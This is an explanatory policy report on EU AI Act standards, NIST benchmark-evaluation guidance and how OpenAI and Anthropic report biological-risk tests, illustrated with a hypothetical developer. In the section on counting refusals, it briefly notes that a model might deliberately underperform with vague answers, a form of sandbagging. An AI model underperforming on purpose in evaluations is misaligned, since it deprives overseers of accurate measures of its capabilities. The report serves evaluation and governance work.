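Even at this pace, most of the standards could not have been ready before August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to apply. The European Union therefore postponed those duties in an amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

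A standard for general-purpose models could take just as long. If the Commission requested one in January 2027 and the drafters matched the pace of EN 18286, it would take effect around June 2030. They could start from the Code, which might save time. But the work could also take longer, because methods for eliciting a model's abilities are still new, whereas companies have had quality management standards for decades.

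### Do the standards fix metrics and thresholds?

The European Commission asked for accuracy specifications that require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their metrics and levels. Providers will therefore usually choose their own metric. Larch's customer might declare that its software agrees with experienced recruiters on 90% of applications, while a competitor declares that its software wrongly rejects 4% of suitable applicants. Both could satisfy such a rule, but nobody could tell from the two figures which product was better.

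The request leaves some room for stricter rules. "Where justified", the standards must include tools and metrics for measuring the accuracy of particular kinds of system against defined levels. This is most feasible where many products do the same narrow task, such as reading number plates. For robustness, the request sets no metric or threshold and only requires the standards to cover everything in Article 15(4) of the Act, which deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies.

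These standards would be hard to extend to the most capable models because the request defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which it has been designed. The software that sorts applications has such a task, but Larch 3 has thousands of possible uses, and Larch did not design it to break into networks. Evaluations under Article 55 often look for abilities that nobody intended, so a drafting committee would have to reconsider what to measure.

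EN 18286 is about a company's procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. The standard's structure follows Article 17 of the Act, according to slides from the British standards body, BSI (2026). Among other things, that article requires written procedures for testing a system before, during and after development, and a statement of how often the tests take place. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes the standard as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An auditor can verify that a company followed its test procedure without judging the resulting score, much as with the Code's procedural requirements.

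The Commission's review could lead to more specific tests. Its reply to the Ombudsman describes the checklist that officials will use, agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to prevent arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. About a dozen officials applied these criteria to all the drafts in February 2025, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

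Much of Appendix 3 of the Code would fail this checklist. Its rules on testers' qualifications, staff time and computing budgets concern the company's competence or resources, and words such as "appropriate" leave many choices to the developer. The Commission presumably applies the criterion about companies less strictly where the law itself regulates how a company is run, since it accepted EN 18286. Still, JTC 21 could not copy the Code into a standard unchanged. The checklist also calls for reproducible tests but does not require different companies to use the same test.

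The request also defines "state of the art" more cautiously than the Code, which takes it to go beyond best practice. In the request, the term means accepted good practice in the field and need not include research that is still experimental. If the Commission used this definition in a request on general-purpose models, a developer could get a presumption of conformity by using older methods than the Code now requires.

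### What could Europe take from ISO and IEC?

ISO and IEC, the two main global standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. European standards bodies can adopt an ISO or IEC standard in full, and the European Commission says they generally prefer to rely on international standards. But for the AI Act, the Commission allows them to adopt such a standard only if its text is compatible with the Act's definitions, aims and obligations.

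ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in 2023, did not meet that condition. The Commission found that it differs fundamentally from the AI Act in how it defines "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own goals, whereas in the AI Act it is the probability and severity of harm. A fine for Larch would be a risk in ISO's sense, and a hospital losing its computer network would be one in the Act's sense. According to BSI's slides, ISO/IEC 42001 also contains nothing on the legal compliance strategy that Article 17 requires. JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286.

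Standards on testing might be easier to adopt. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort items into categories. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, describes mathematical methods for checking the robustness of neural networks. Both suit narrow systems better than a model that works through a hacking task for 500 rounds. A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers AI testing more generally and includes work on red-teaming, so it is closer to what the AI Office needs.

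Larch would not have to wait for Europe to adopt any of these international standards. Recital (d) of the Code's safety chapter lets signatories rely on them to the extent that they cover the Code's provisions. If ISO and IEC published a good red-teaming procedure, Larch could follow it and explain this in its Model Report, but a competitor could follow a different standard or none.

### Who writes the standards, and who can watch?

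Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that also criticised the drafting of the Code, says large companies dominate JTC 21. By the group's count, which Euronews reported in January 2025, 54 of the committee's 143 members worked for companies and another 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Microsoft and IBM had four representatives each. Civil society accounted for 9% of members.

The European Commission replied with different figures. In a 2025 questionnaire on diversity in JTC 21's working groups, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both counts may be right, because the first covers the committee and the second covers its working groups, and a self-employed consultant might count as business in the first and as independent in the second. Outsiders can't check, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform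 that requires a login. Even Commission officials can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

The Commission also argues that industry should have a central role, because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It points out that Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. A trade union representative chairs the task group on inclusiveness.

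The secrecy of the drafting is harder to justify. CEN and CENELEC do not publish JTC 21's minutes or working documents, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

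The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes part of EU law. In March 2024, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they have legal effects. The Commission argues that a standard has these effects only once it is cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing earlier papers would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. By that argument, the public interest in disclosure has covered EN 18286 since October 2026.

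The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the same public interest extends to minutes, agendas and lists of participants.

CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public. JTC 21 has a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and anyone can comment during an enquiry. The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would therefore exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a fair objection to a ban, but publishing the experts' employers would not exclude anyone.

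The European Ombudsman closed the case, finding no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she called for more openness in her announcement of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

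Both complaints would be more serious if JTC 21 started work on the most capable models. Few companies fall under Article 55, and many of the people who know how to draw out a model's full ability work for them. The Commission published successive drafts of the Code, so outsiders could see when the performance indicators were removed. But if JTC 21 dropped a similar requirement before the enquiry, the public might never know it had existed.

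## What do NIST and the international network of AI institutes tell evaluators to do?

The most detailed official instructions for running an AI benchmark are voluntary and come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST calibrates instruments and supplies reference materials to laboratories, so it has long worked on making measurements agree.

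### Who writes the guidance

NIST's AI testing centre was first called the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its evaluation guidance. By October 2026 it had become CAISSI, where "SSI" stands for "Standards for Super Intelligence".

The centre develops guidelines, signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its focus, which overlaps with the Code's list of risks. The page also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the centre's tasks. The AI Office therefore can't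 expect the centre to write guidance with the Code in mind, though this doesn't make the centre's statistics any worse.

The US government also has a framework for testing top models before release, but The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was refusing to disclose information about it.

### The draft on benchmark tests, practice by practice

CAISI released the draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. In an automated benchmark, software grades the answers. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. They are mainly for technical staff at companies that build or use AI and at outside testers. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. More than eight months later, NIST had still not listed a final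 version in its news.

The practices come in three groups. The first begins with Practice 1.1, in which evaluators define what they want to find out. Larch might want to know whether Larch 3 is better at hacking than its predecessor, or whether a criminal gang could use it against a hospital. For the second question, an average score may be the wrong measure, since the gang needs only one success. The draft lists measuring extreme cases as an emerging practice and notes that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior".

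Under Practice 1.2, evaluators choose benchmarks that fit the objective. NIST has found that claims about an AI system's abilities often don't match what the benchmark measured. A high score on school arithmetic problems, for example, is weak evidence of general "mathematical reasoning". Evaluators must also consider whether a model saw the questions in training.

The second group covers designing and running the test. Practice 2.1 has four design principles: comparability, external validity, cost control and "performance optimization", NIST's term for elicitation. Evaluators choose and document the settings, such as the number of attempts per task, and can repeat the test with different prompts to see how much the wording affects the results. The other practices in this group cover writing the code, tracking results (2.3) and debugging (2.4).

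The third group covers analysis and reporting. Under Practice 3.1, evaluators should quantify the uncertainty that comes from the model's varying answers to the same question and from the choice of questions. The guidance also warns that the statistics may leave out other factors, such as the format of the prompt. Under Practice 3.2, evaluators should share details and data, and consider publishing the result for each question as well as the total. Releasing transcripts (full records of what the model did) is an emerging practice. Under Practice 3.3, claims should be "qualified", so Larch should report that its model solved 55% of 40 tasks under stated conditions, not that it "cannot hack a company".

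### What commenters asked NIST to change

Researchers at Princeton University welcomed the draft's structure but thought it relied too heavily on accuracy. The draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether a model is consistent. They also want evaluators to report how serious failures are, because an agent that returns its results in the wrong format gets the same zero for the task as one that deletes a company's database.

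Their strongest argument is for releasing transcripts. When they examined full records from the customer service benchmark τ-bench, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model, which the final scores did not reveal. They therefore asked NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation of agents.

The National Fair Housing Alliance applied the draft to the question of whether language models steer homebuyers towards particular areas because of their race. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the alliance and 17 other civil-society groups concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come in the first group of practices. An evaluator can run a test perfectly and still miss discrimination if nobody decided to look for it. The groups want NIST to include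 testing for discrimination in the objectives, support benchmarks for fields such as housing and lending, and recommend what to do when a test reveals harm.

NFHA also reported two practical problems. Automated scoring missed invented facts and faulty prompt templates that manual checks of the raw data caught. And a company can withdraw the language model that an evaluator uses as a grader, which breaks the test. A new grader may produce a different score from last year's even if the tested model has not changed, which would make scores harder to compare over time.

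The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to cover tests used for certification and to consider readers without technical training, because evaluation results are increasingly used for credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance.

CAISI had announced that it did not plan to publish the comments. By early December 2026, NIST's news pages showed neither a reply nor a revised draft, so outsiders can't tell which suggestions CAISI has accepted.

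### One score, two accuracies

NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, is a finished report on statistics by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, published in February 2026. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all possible questions similar to those. Evaluators often report the two as one number.

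The best estimate is usually about the same for both, but the uncertainty differs. Suppose Larch 3 has an 80% chance of solving each of 20 tasks on any attempt, and a 30% chance of solving each of 20 others. Its true accuracy on these 40 tasks is 55%. Suppose its measured accuracy is also 55%.

The model's own randomness contributes a variance of 0.185 per attempt, the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.3 × 0.7. For benchmark accuracy, this is the only source of error:

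standard error = √(0.185 ÷ (40 × number of runs))

For generalized accuracy, Larch could also have been lucky or unlucky in its choice of tasks. The chances of success lie 25 points above or below the average, so their variance is 0.25², or 0.0625:

standard error = √(0.0625 ÷ 40 + 0.185 ÷ (40 × number of runs))

| Runs of each task | Estimate | 95% interval for these 40 tasks | 95% interval for all similar tasks |
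|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | ±13 points | ±15 points |
| 10 | 55% | ±4 points | ±9 points |
| Unlimited | 55% | ±0 points | ±8 points |

Only new tasks could bring the interval for similar tasks below about 8 points.

Suppose a competitor's model is run on the same test, also ten times per task, and scores 45%, with a 70% chance of success on each of half the tasks and 20% on each of the rest. Larch 3 leads by 10 points on these 40 tasks, with a margin of error of 6 points, so it is clearly better on them. For similar tasks in general, the margin of error could be as large as 12 points if the two models do badly on different tasks, and the lead might then be due to chance. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

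The AI Office usually needs generalized accuracy, because criminals would attack systems other than the 40 machines that Larch built. But generalized accuracy covers only other small, deliberately insecure systems, not a guarded hospital network.

### How to estimate the two accuracies

The most common method, the simple average, gives Larch's single run of 40 tasks its interval of about 15 points either way. That interval is right for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

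A better simple method, which Keller and colleagues call "regression-free", uses several runs of each question. For generalized accuracy, an evaluator averages the runs for each question, then calculates the interval from those averages. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark for analyzing single-cell biology data, uses this approach. Each model attempts each of 394 tasks three times, so its average on any task is 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, and the interval comes from the spread of these 394 averages.

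Keller and colleagues compare these methods with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which statisticians have long used in other fields. In its simplest form, such a model can be written as:

log(pₘᵢ ÷ (1 − pₘᵢ)) = aₘ − dᵢ, where dᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

- pₘᵢ is the probability that model m answers question i correctly on one attempt.
- The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It turns a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number of any size.
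- aₘ is the ability of model m, and each AI model gets its own value.
- dᵢ is the difficulty of question i. A higher value makes success less likely.
- N(0, σ²) is a bell curve centred on zero. The equation treats the difficulties as random draws from this curve, and σ measures how widely they vary.

The method is called "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed and difficulties as random, and "generalized" because the outcome is a success or failure rather than a measurement such as height.

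A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving a question of average difficulty, a 27% chance of solving a hard one with a difficulty of 2, and a 95% chance of solving an easy one with a difficulty of −2. Averaging these chances over the whole bell curve of difficulties gives the generalized accuracy.

Other researchers have started to use similar models. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits one to language models' accuracy, with a separate random term for each prompt. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) fits one to experts' judgements of peer reviews, with scientific papers in place of questions. The evidence for a difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 was borderline in a simpler analysis (p = 0.046) and much stronger in the mixed model (p < 0.001).

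### What 22 models showed

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. In the results NIST shows for a selection of the models on GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy but intervals of different widths. For generalized accuracy, the simple average had the widest intervals and the GLMM the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the regression-free intervals were much narrower than those of the simple average.

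The GLMM is more precise because it assumes more about the questions. If their difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution, its interval may be misleading. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and a regulator should ask whether they did.

The difficulty estimates are useful in themselves because they can point to faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels, such as "undergraduate" or "expert", were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Risk tiers such as METR's, which measure the difficulty of hacking tasks by how long people take to do them, may therefore also be a poor guide to what is hard for models. However, the writers' labels may have been poor, and timing people is a better method than asking for a label.

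Two sets of tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why evaluators should look beyond the average score. A group of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. The penguin questions varied more in difficulty, but the models answered each one more consistently across repeated runs. Repeated runs would therefore help more with "Formal Fallacies", and new questions would help more with "Penguins in a Table".

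However, a GLMM cannot make Larch's 55% comparable with a competitor's 70% on different tasks. It measures each AI model's ability relative to the average difficulty of the tasks in that model's own test, and the competitor's average task may be easier. The two companies could link their scales if their tests shared some tasks, or if a third AI model attempted both tests, but the Code requires neither.

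### What the international network adds

The international network of AI institutes has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its members and outside experts met in San Diego in December 2025. According to NIST, their preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. The network completed its first best-practice guide in July 2026, when it met in Seoul. The guide builds on AI 800-2 and is intended for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks.

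The most useful contribution from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a rule for when two of NIST's principles conflict. An evaluator comparing two models would like to give both the same prompt, but if that prompt suits only one of them, the test underestimates the other. Under the network's rule, the scoring criteria and grader should always be the same, but the prompts and settings used to produce answers can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.

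Since the Code also requires developers to look for a model's full ability, an evaluator could use this rule to compare Larch 3 with a competitor's model, grading both in the same way and adapting the prompts to each. The evaluator would then need to put equal effort into both models, but the guide does not define equal effort.

The network also advises evaluators to use separate data for elicitation and for the final score. Otherwise they might adjust the prompts until the model does well on those particular tasks, which would overstate its ability. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with 2 to 5 tasks, tuning the prompts on 70 to 80% of the full set of tasks, and using the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score.

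If Larch used 3 of its 40 tasks for exploration and 28 for tuning, it would have 9 left for the final score. With one attempt at each, a score of about 55% would have an interval of roughly 32 points either way. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. Larch would need many more tasks to split them this way and still get a useful score.

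Other recommendations require fewer resources. Evaluators should check automated graders against human judgements, record the model version and the company hosting it, and keep full logs. The network also considers it best practice for evaluators to write down and approve their experiments before they start working with the model. This would stop Larch from choosing whichever scoring rule gave the more convenient result after running five attempts per task.

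In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI says it hopes agreement between the institutes will make evaluations more comparable. Such agreement should help when several evaluators test models on the same benchmark. It will help less with the most dangerous abilities, because the guide excludes most of the methods the Code relies on to assess them.

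| What the network's guide excludes | Where the Code needs it |
|---|---|
| Agentic tests | Hacking tasks, and other tests with the tools that users or attackers would have |
| Safeguard and red-team tests | Showing that filters and refusals withstand attack |
| Uplift studies with people | Estimating how much a model helps with a dangerous task |
| Tests of a model's tendencies | Assessing loss of human control |
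| Building new evaluations | Any risk for which existing benchmarks are too easy or do not exist |
| Interpretation of results | Deciding whether a model has reached a risk tier |

Larch's hacking test is outside the guide's scope both because the model works as an agent and because Larch wrote the tasks itself. The network says many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for more detail. UK AISI says the members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance. There is no such plan yet for guidance on interpreting results, which is the hardest part for a regulator.

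### NIST's draft beside Appendix 3

Appendix 3 of the Code contains the rules for evaluations in a full risk assessment. AI 800-2 covers some of the same topics, and the last column below shows which document is more detailed or stricter.

| Appendix 3 | Draft AI 800-2 | Goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity, for example through large enough samples and test data kept out of training | Practices on leaked questions (1.2), debugging (2.4) and uncertainty (3.1) | 800-2 |
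| External validity | A design principle (2.1), plus qualified claims (3.3) | Neither |
| Reproducibility | Documented settings (2.1), tracked results (2.3) and shared data (3.2) | 800-2 |
| Elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches misusers and expected use | Performance optimisation, depending on the objective (2.1) | Appendix 3 |
| Tests of safeguards under attack | Outside its focus on capabilities | Appendix 3 |
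| Qualified staff, deep access to the model, enough time and computing power | Cost control as a design principle (2.1) | Appendix 3 |
| Independent external evaluators, unless an exemption applies | Voluntary advice that such evaluators can use | Appendix 3 |
| No requirement of comparability | Comparability as a design principle (2.1) | 800-2 |

AI 800-2 is stronger on the technical quality of a test. Larch could follow it to calculate margins of error and cite it as evidence of rigour. The AI Office could also ask signatories for task-by-task results, as in Practice 3.2, so that it would not have to depend on the five random samples the Code guarantees.

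The Code's Appendix 3 sets stricter requirements than NIST's draft for what a developer must put into the test. Under the draft, Larch could measure its model's typical performance with modest elicitation, as long as it stated that objective, whereas the Code requires its elicitation to match that of the attackers in its own risk scenarios. A company that followed only the draft could therefore produce a precise, well-documented score that was far too low for the Code's purposes.

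Even if Larch and its competitor followed both documents, their scores would come from different tasks. NIST's comparability principle helps an evaluator who designs one test for several models, but it doesn't lead two companies to choose the same test.

### Guidance on misuse and uplift

An older NIST document, AI 800-1, gives developers practices for managing the risk that people deliberately use a model to cause harm. This makes it closer in purpose to the Code than AI 800-2 is. The US AI Safety Institute published the second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in the last days of the Biden administration and accepted comments until 15 March 2025. NIST's news list showed no final version by early December 2026. Larch can still cite the document as a source of good practice, but its authority is weak while it remains a draft.

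On 24 November 2026, NIST released draft practices for uplift trials, one of the methods that the network left out. NIST is accepting comments on the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until 22 February 2027 ("SI" stands for super intelligence). Common practices would be valuable because the result of an uplift trial depends on whom the researchers recruit, how much time they allow and which ordinary tools they give the comparison group.

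Another draft, AI 200-2 (August 2026), could make results less comparable because it gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". Tailored assessments suit a hospital choosing a system for its own work, but not a regulator comparing two developers' models.

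### Tests on data that developers have not seen

NIST announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) on 27 July 2026. The programme uses a fixed test. NIST keeps the data secret from developers so that it doesn't leak into training data, and applies the same metrics and scoring to every model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that developers can submit models voluntarily and see how they compare with competing systems.

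Outside experts can also contribute datasets and tasks. NIST then tests leading models on them and gives the contributors comparative results. This could appeal to a European university or even the AI Office, since neither would have to build its own testing infrastructure. But the first of the programme's four phases accepts only a limited number of outside models and tasks.

So far, AITE covers models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and video-based public safety tasks. None of these areas corresponds directly to the Code's four risks, although some genomics tasks might require knowledge also relevant to biological weapons. NIST warns against using early results on a few datasets to predict performance across all real-world uses.

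DualChem, a benchmark on chemical risk, is closer to what the AI Office needs. The data company Scale AI published it in October 2026 as the first benchmark from its partnership with NIST's centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Larch could use it in its assessment of chemical weapons risk.

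## Can a regulator compare what developers report today?

A regulator mostly cannot compare what developers report about biological weapons, one of the risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a long account of their biological tests in September 2026. The two companies had one test in common, a few that were only superficially similar, and many that only one of them used.

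GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance, came to a similar conclusion in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on 19 October. The paper describes three problems for the AI Office. Biological evaluations are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Developers mostly test for an ordinary public release and pay less consistent attention to other ways of offering a model, such as special access for vetted users. The Office also sees little of how developers monitor and respond to biological findings. GovAI attributes these problems to the "considerable discretion" that current requirements give developers.

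GovAI has an interest in the matter because it belongs to a consortium that won an AI Office contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. This is according to SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that builds tests of biological risk and is also a member. But Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had already made the same complaint in July, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They found that existing evaluations differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which threats they cover, what baseline they use, how they score answers and how they decide that a result is worrying. Anyone can also check the finding against the companies' documents.

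### One test that both companies ran

The shared test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions from SecureBio about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some questions include a picture. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one.

The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. A system card is a public report on a model's abilities and safety, separate from the Model Report that goes to the AI Office.

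| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as successes | 58% |
| Human baseline | 36 virology experts, average 22.1% | The same average |
| Level that the company treats as notable | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of the experts | 22.1% |
| Handling of refusals | Both scores published | For several refusal-prone scores, an earlier version without safeguards |

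GPT-6 Astra scores 2 points below Mythos 5.1 if refusals count as failures and 5 points above it if they count as successes. SecureBio also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and left out the questions it refused. That version scored 57.8%, practically tied with Mythos 5.1.

These gaps would mean little even if the companies had agreed on refusals, because a score on 322 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The software matters too. Anthropic had updated its version of the test to support newer models' reasoning settings, and it reports scores for two older models on both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the old version and 55% on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%, so Opus 5 led by 3 points on the old version and trailed by 4 on the new one. Anthropic reasonably doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and by the same reasoning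 a gap of 2 or 5 points between two companies doesn't mean much either.

It is also unclear which version of Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Anthropic first says it ran all the evaluations in that part of the card on the final model. It later says that several scores on tests that tend to trigger refusals come from an earlier "helpful-only" version, but doesn't specify which version it used for the virology test.

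An official can still learn from these two scores that, by any way of counting, both models score more than twice as high as the average expert and neither is clearly ahead. This lets the official compare the two developers, but only on how well their models answer questions about laboratory work.

### How should a refusal count?

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, so a raw test score can understate a model's capability. The company therefore also counts refusals as successes, to get what it calls "a conservative upper bound on performance".

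Suppose Larch gives its model 100 biology tasks. The model solves 50, fails 30 and refuses 20. The last column of the table applies the same three conventions to one of OpenAI's tests, which has 60 questions on tacit knowledge (know-how people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down).

| How refusals count | Larch's 100 tasks | GPT-6 Astra on 60 tacit-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 50% | 63% |
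| Left out of the total | 62.5% (50 of 80) | about 86% (38 of 44) |
| As successes | 70% | 90% |

OpenAI published the 63% and the 90%. The gap between them corresponds to 16 of the 60 questions, which gives the 86%.

Counting refusals as successes is defensible in a safety test because Larch wants to know what its model could do if somebody got round the refusals. The model might have solved anywhere from none to all of the 20 tasks it refused, so its score without refusals would be between 50% and 70%. If Larch's threshold for concern is 75%, Larch can conclude that the model is below it on this test. If the threshold is 60%, Larch can't rule out that the model has reached it and should take precautions.

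Leaving refusals out of the total gives a figure in the middle, but assumes that the model would do as well on the refused tasks as on the others. That may be wrong, because a model trained for safety will mostly refuse the dangerous tasks, which could be harder or easier than the rest.

The upper bound fails if the model holds back without openly refusing, because a deliberately vague answer might count as wrong. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI guards against this by also counting "safe completions", which don't fully answer the question, as successes.

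The convention works badly for ranking models, though. A model that refused every question would score 100%. Suppose Larch trains its next model to be more cautious, and it solves 40 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 40. Its score rises from 70% to 80% although its knowledge of biology has not improved. A competitor's model that rarely refuses would look safer.

Something like this happened with GPT-6 Astra, which refused more often than earlier OpenAI models on some of these tests. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of its scores mostly to safety training. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, also describes the few large increases as likely artefacts of the adjustment. How refusals are counted also affects whether the model exceeds OpenAI's thresholds. It does so on two of four tests if refusals count as failures, and on three if they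 count as successes. The third is the tacit-knowledge test, which has a threshold of 80%.

OpenAI publishes both scores, so readers can use the one it did not choose. Any developer could let readers do the same by reporting how many tasks its model solved, failed and refused.

Anthropic's helpful-only version avoids most refusals, but it was an earlier version of the model and still occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic also suspects that some weaknesses its expert testers found were more pronounced in this version than in the final model. A score from a helpful-only model may therefore be too low, and counting refusals would not give the highest possible score.

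### One partner, two different tests

Both companies also report a test of "AAV capsid packaging prediction" from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. AAVs are harmless viruses that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells, and the capsid is the virus's protein shell. The model must predict which altered shells will still work. The companies use the test as an indirect measure of whether a model could help design new biological agents.

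OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models quite different problems, although the two tests share a name and a partner. GPT-6 Astra could search the web and received 5,000 sequences with known results, then had to rank 1,100 others. Mythos 5.1 had no internet access and had to judge 1,000 unpublished sequences without any known results for them. It had a powerful graphics processor, up to 24 hours and two million tokens, and tried each version of the task eight times.

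The companies also scored the answers differently. OpenAI used Spearman correlation, which is 0 if the model's ranking is unrelated to the true one and 1 if the two match exactly. Anthropic used AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen faulty one. A score of 0.5 is well above guessing on Spearman correlation but equal to guessing on AUROC.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, below its threshold of 0.600, while Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 exceeded its benchmark of notable capability. The companies set these thresholds differently, so the results don't show that Mythos 5.1 is the more dangerous model. To exceed Anthropic's benchmark, a model had to beat ESM-2, a freely available protein model, while relying on its own knowledge. In OpenAI's test, ESM-2 scored 0.288, well below GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had set its threshold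 the way Anthropic did, it might have reported a pass too, though GPT-6 Astra was helped by 5,000 examples and Mythos 5.1 had no such help.

### Which pairs of results can an official compare?

The table covers the main results on biological risk that look as if they might be comparable.

| OpenAI's result | Anthropic's result | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| Virology test: 55.8% to 63.1% | 58% | Roughly. Same questions, but different handling of refusals and possibly different settings |
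| AAV test: 0.528, below threshold | Above benchmark | No. Different data, help, scoring and thresholds |
| Fixing laboratory protocols: 48.4% to 63.5% on 156 short-answer questions | Two long virology tasks: 0.81 and 0.87 | No. Short answers against long chains of steps |
| SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening: 0.728 | An older SecureBio test: all criteria met for 1 of 10 pathogens | No. Different tests and scoring |
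| "High" capability | "CB-1" capability | Partly. Similar definitions, but different evidence |

Comparisons with people have similar problems, because a claim that a model "outperforms experts" could refer to any of several baselines. For its protocol test, OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs. For its tacit knowledge test, it used the most common expert answer to each question, which usually gives a better score than a typical expert's. Anthropic compared its model's average with the average virologist on one test, and with the 75th percentile and the best of 57 people on another.

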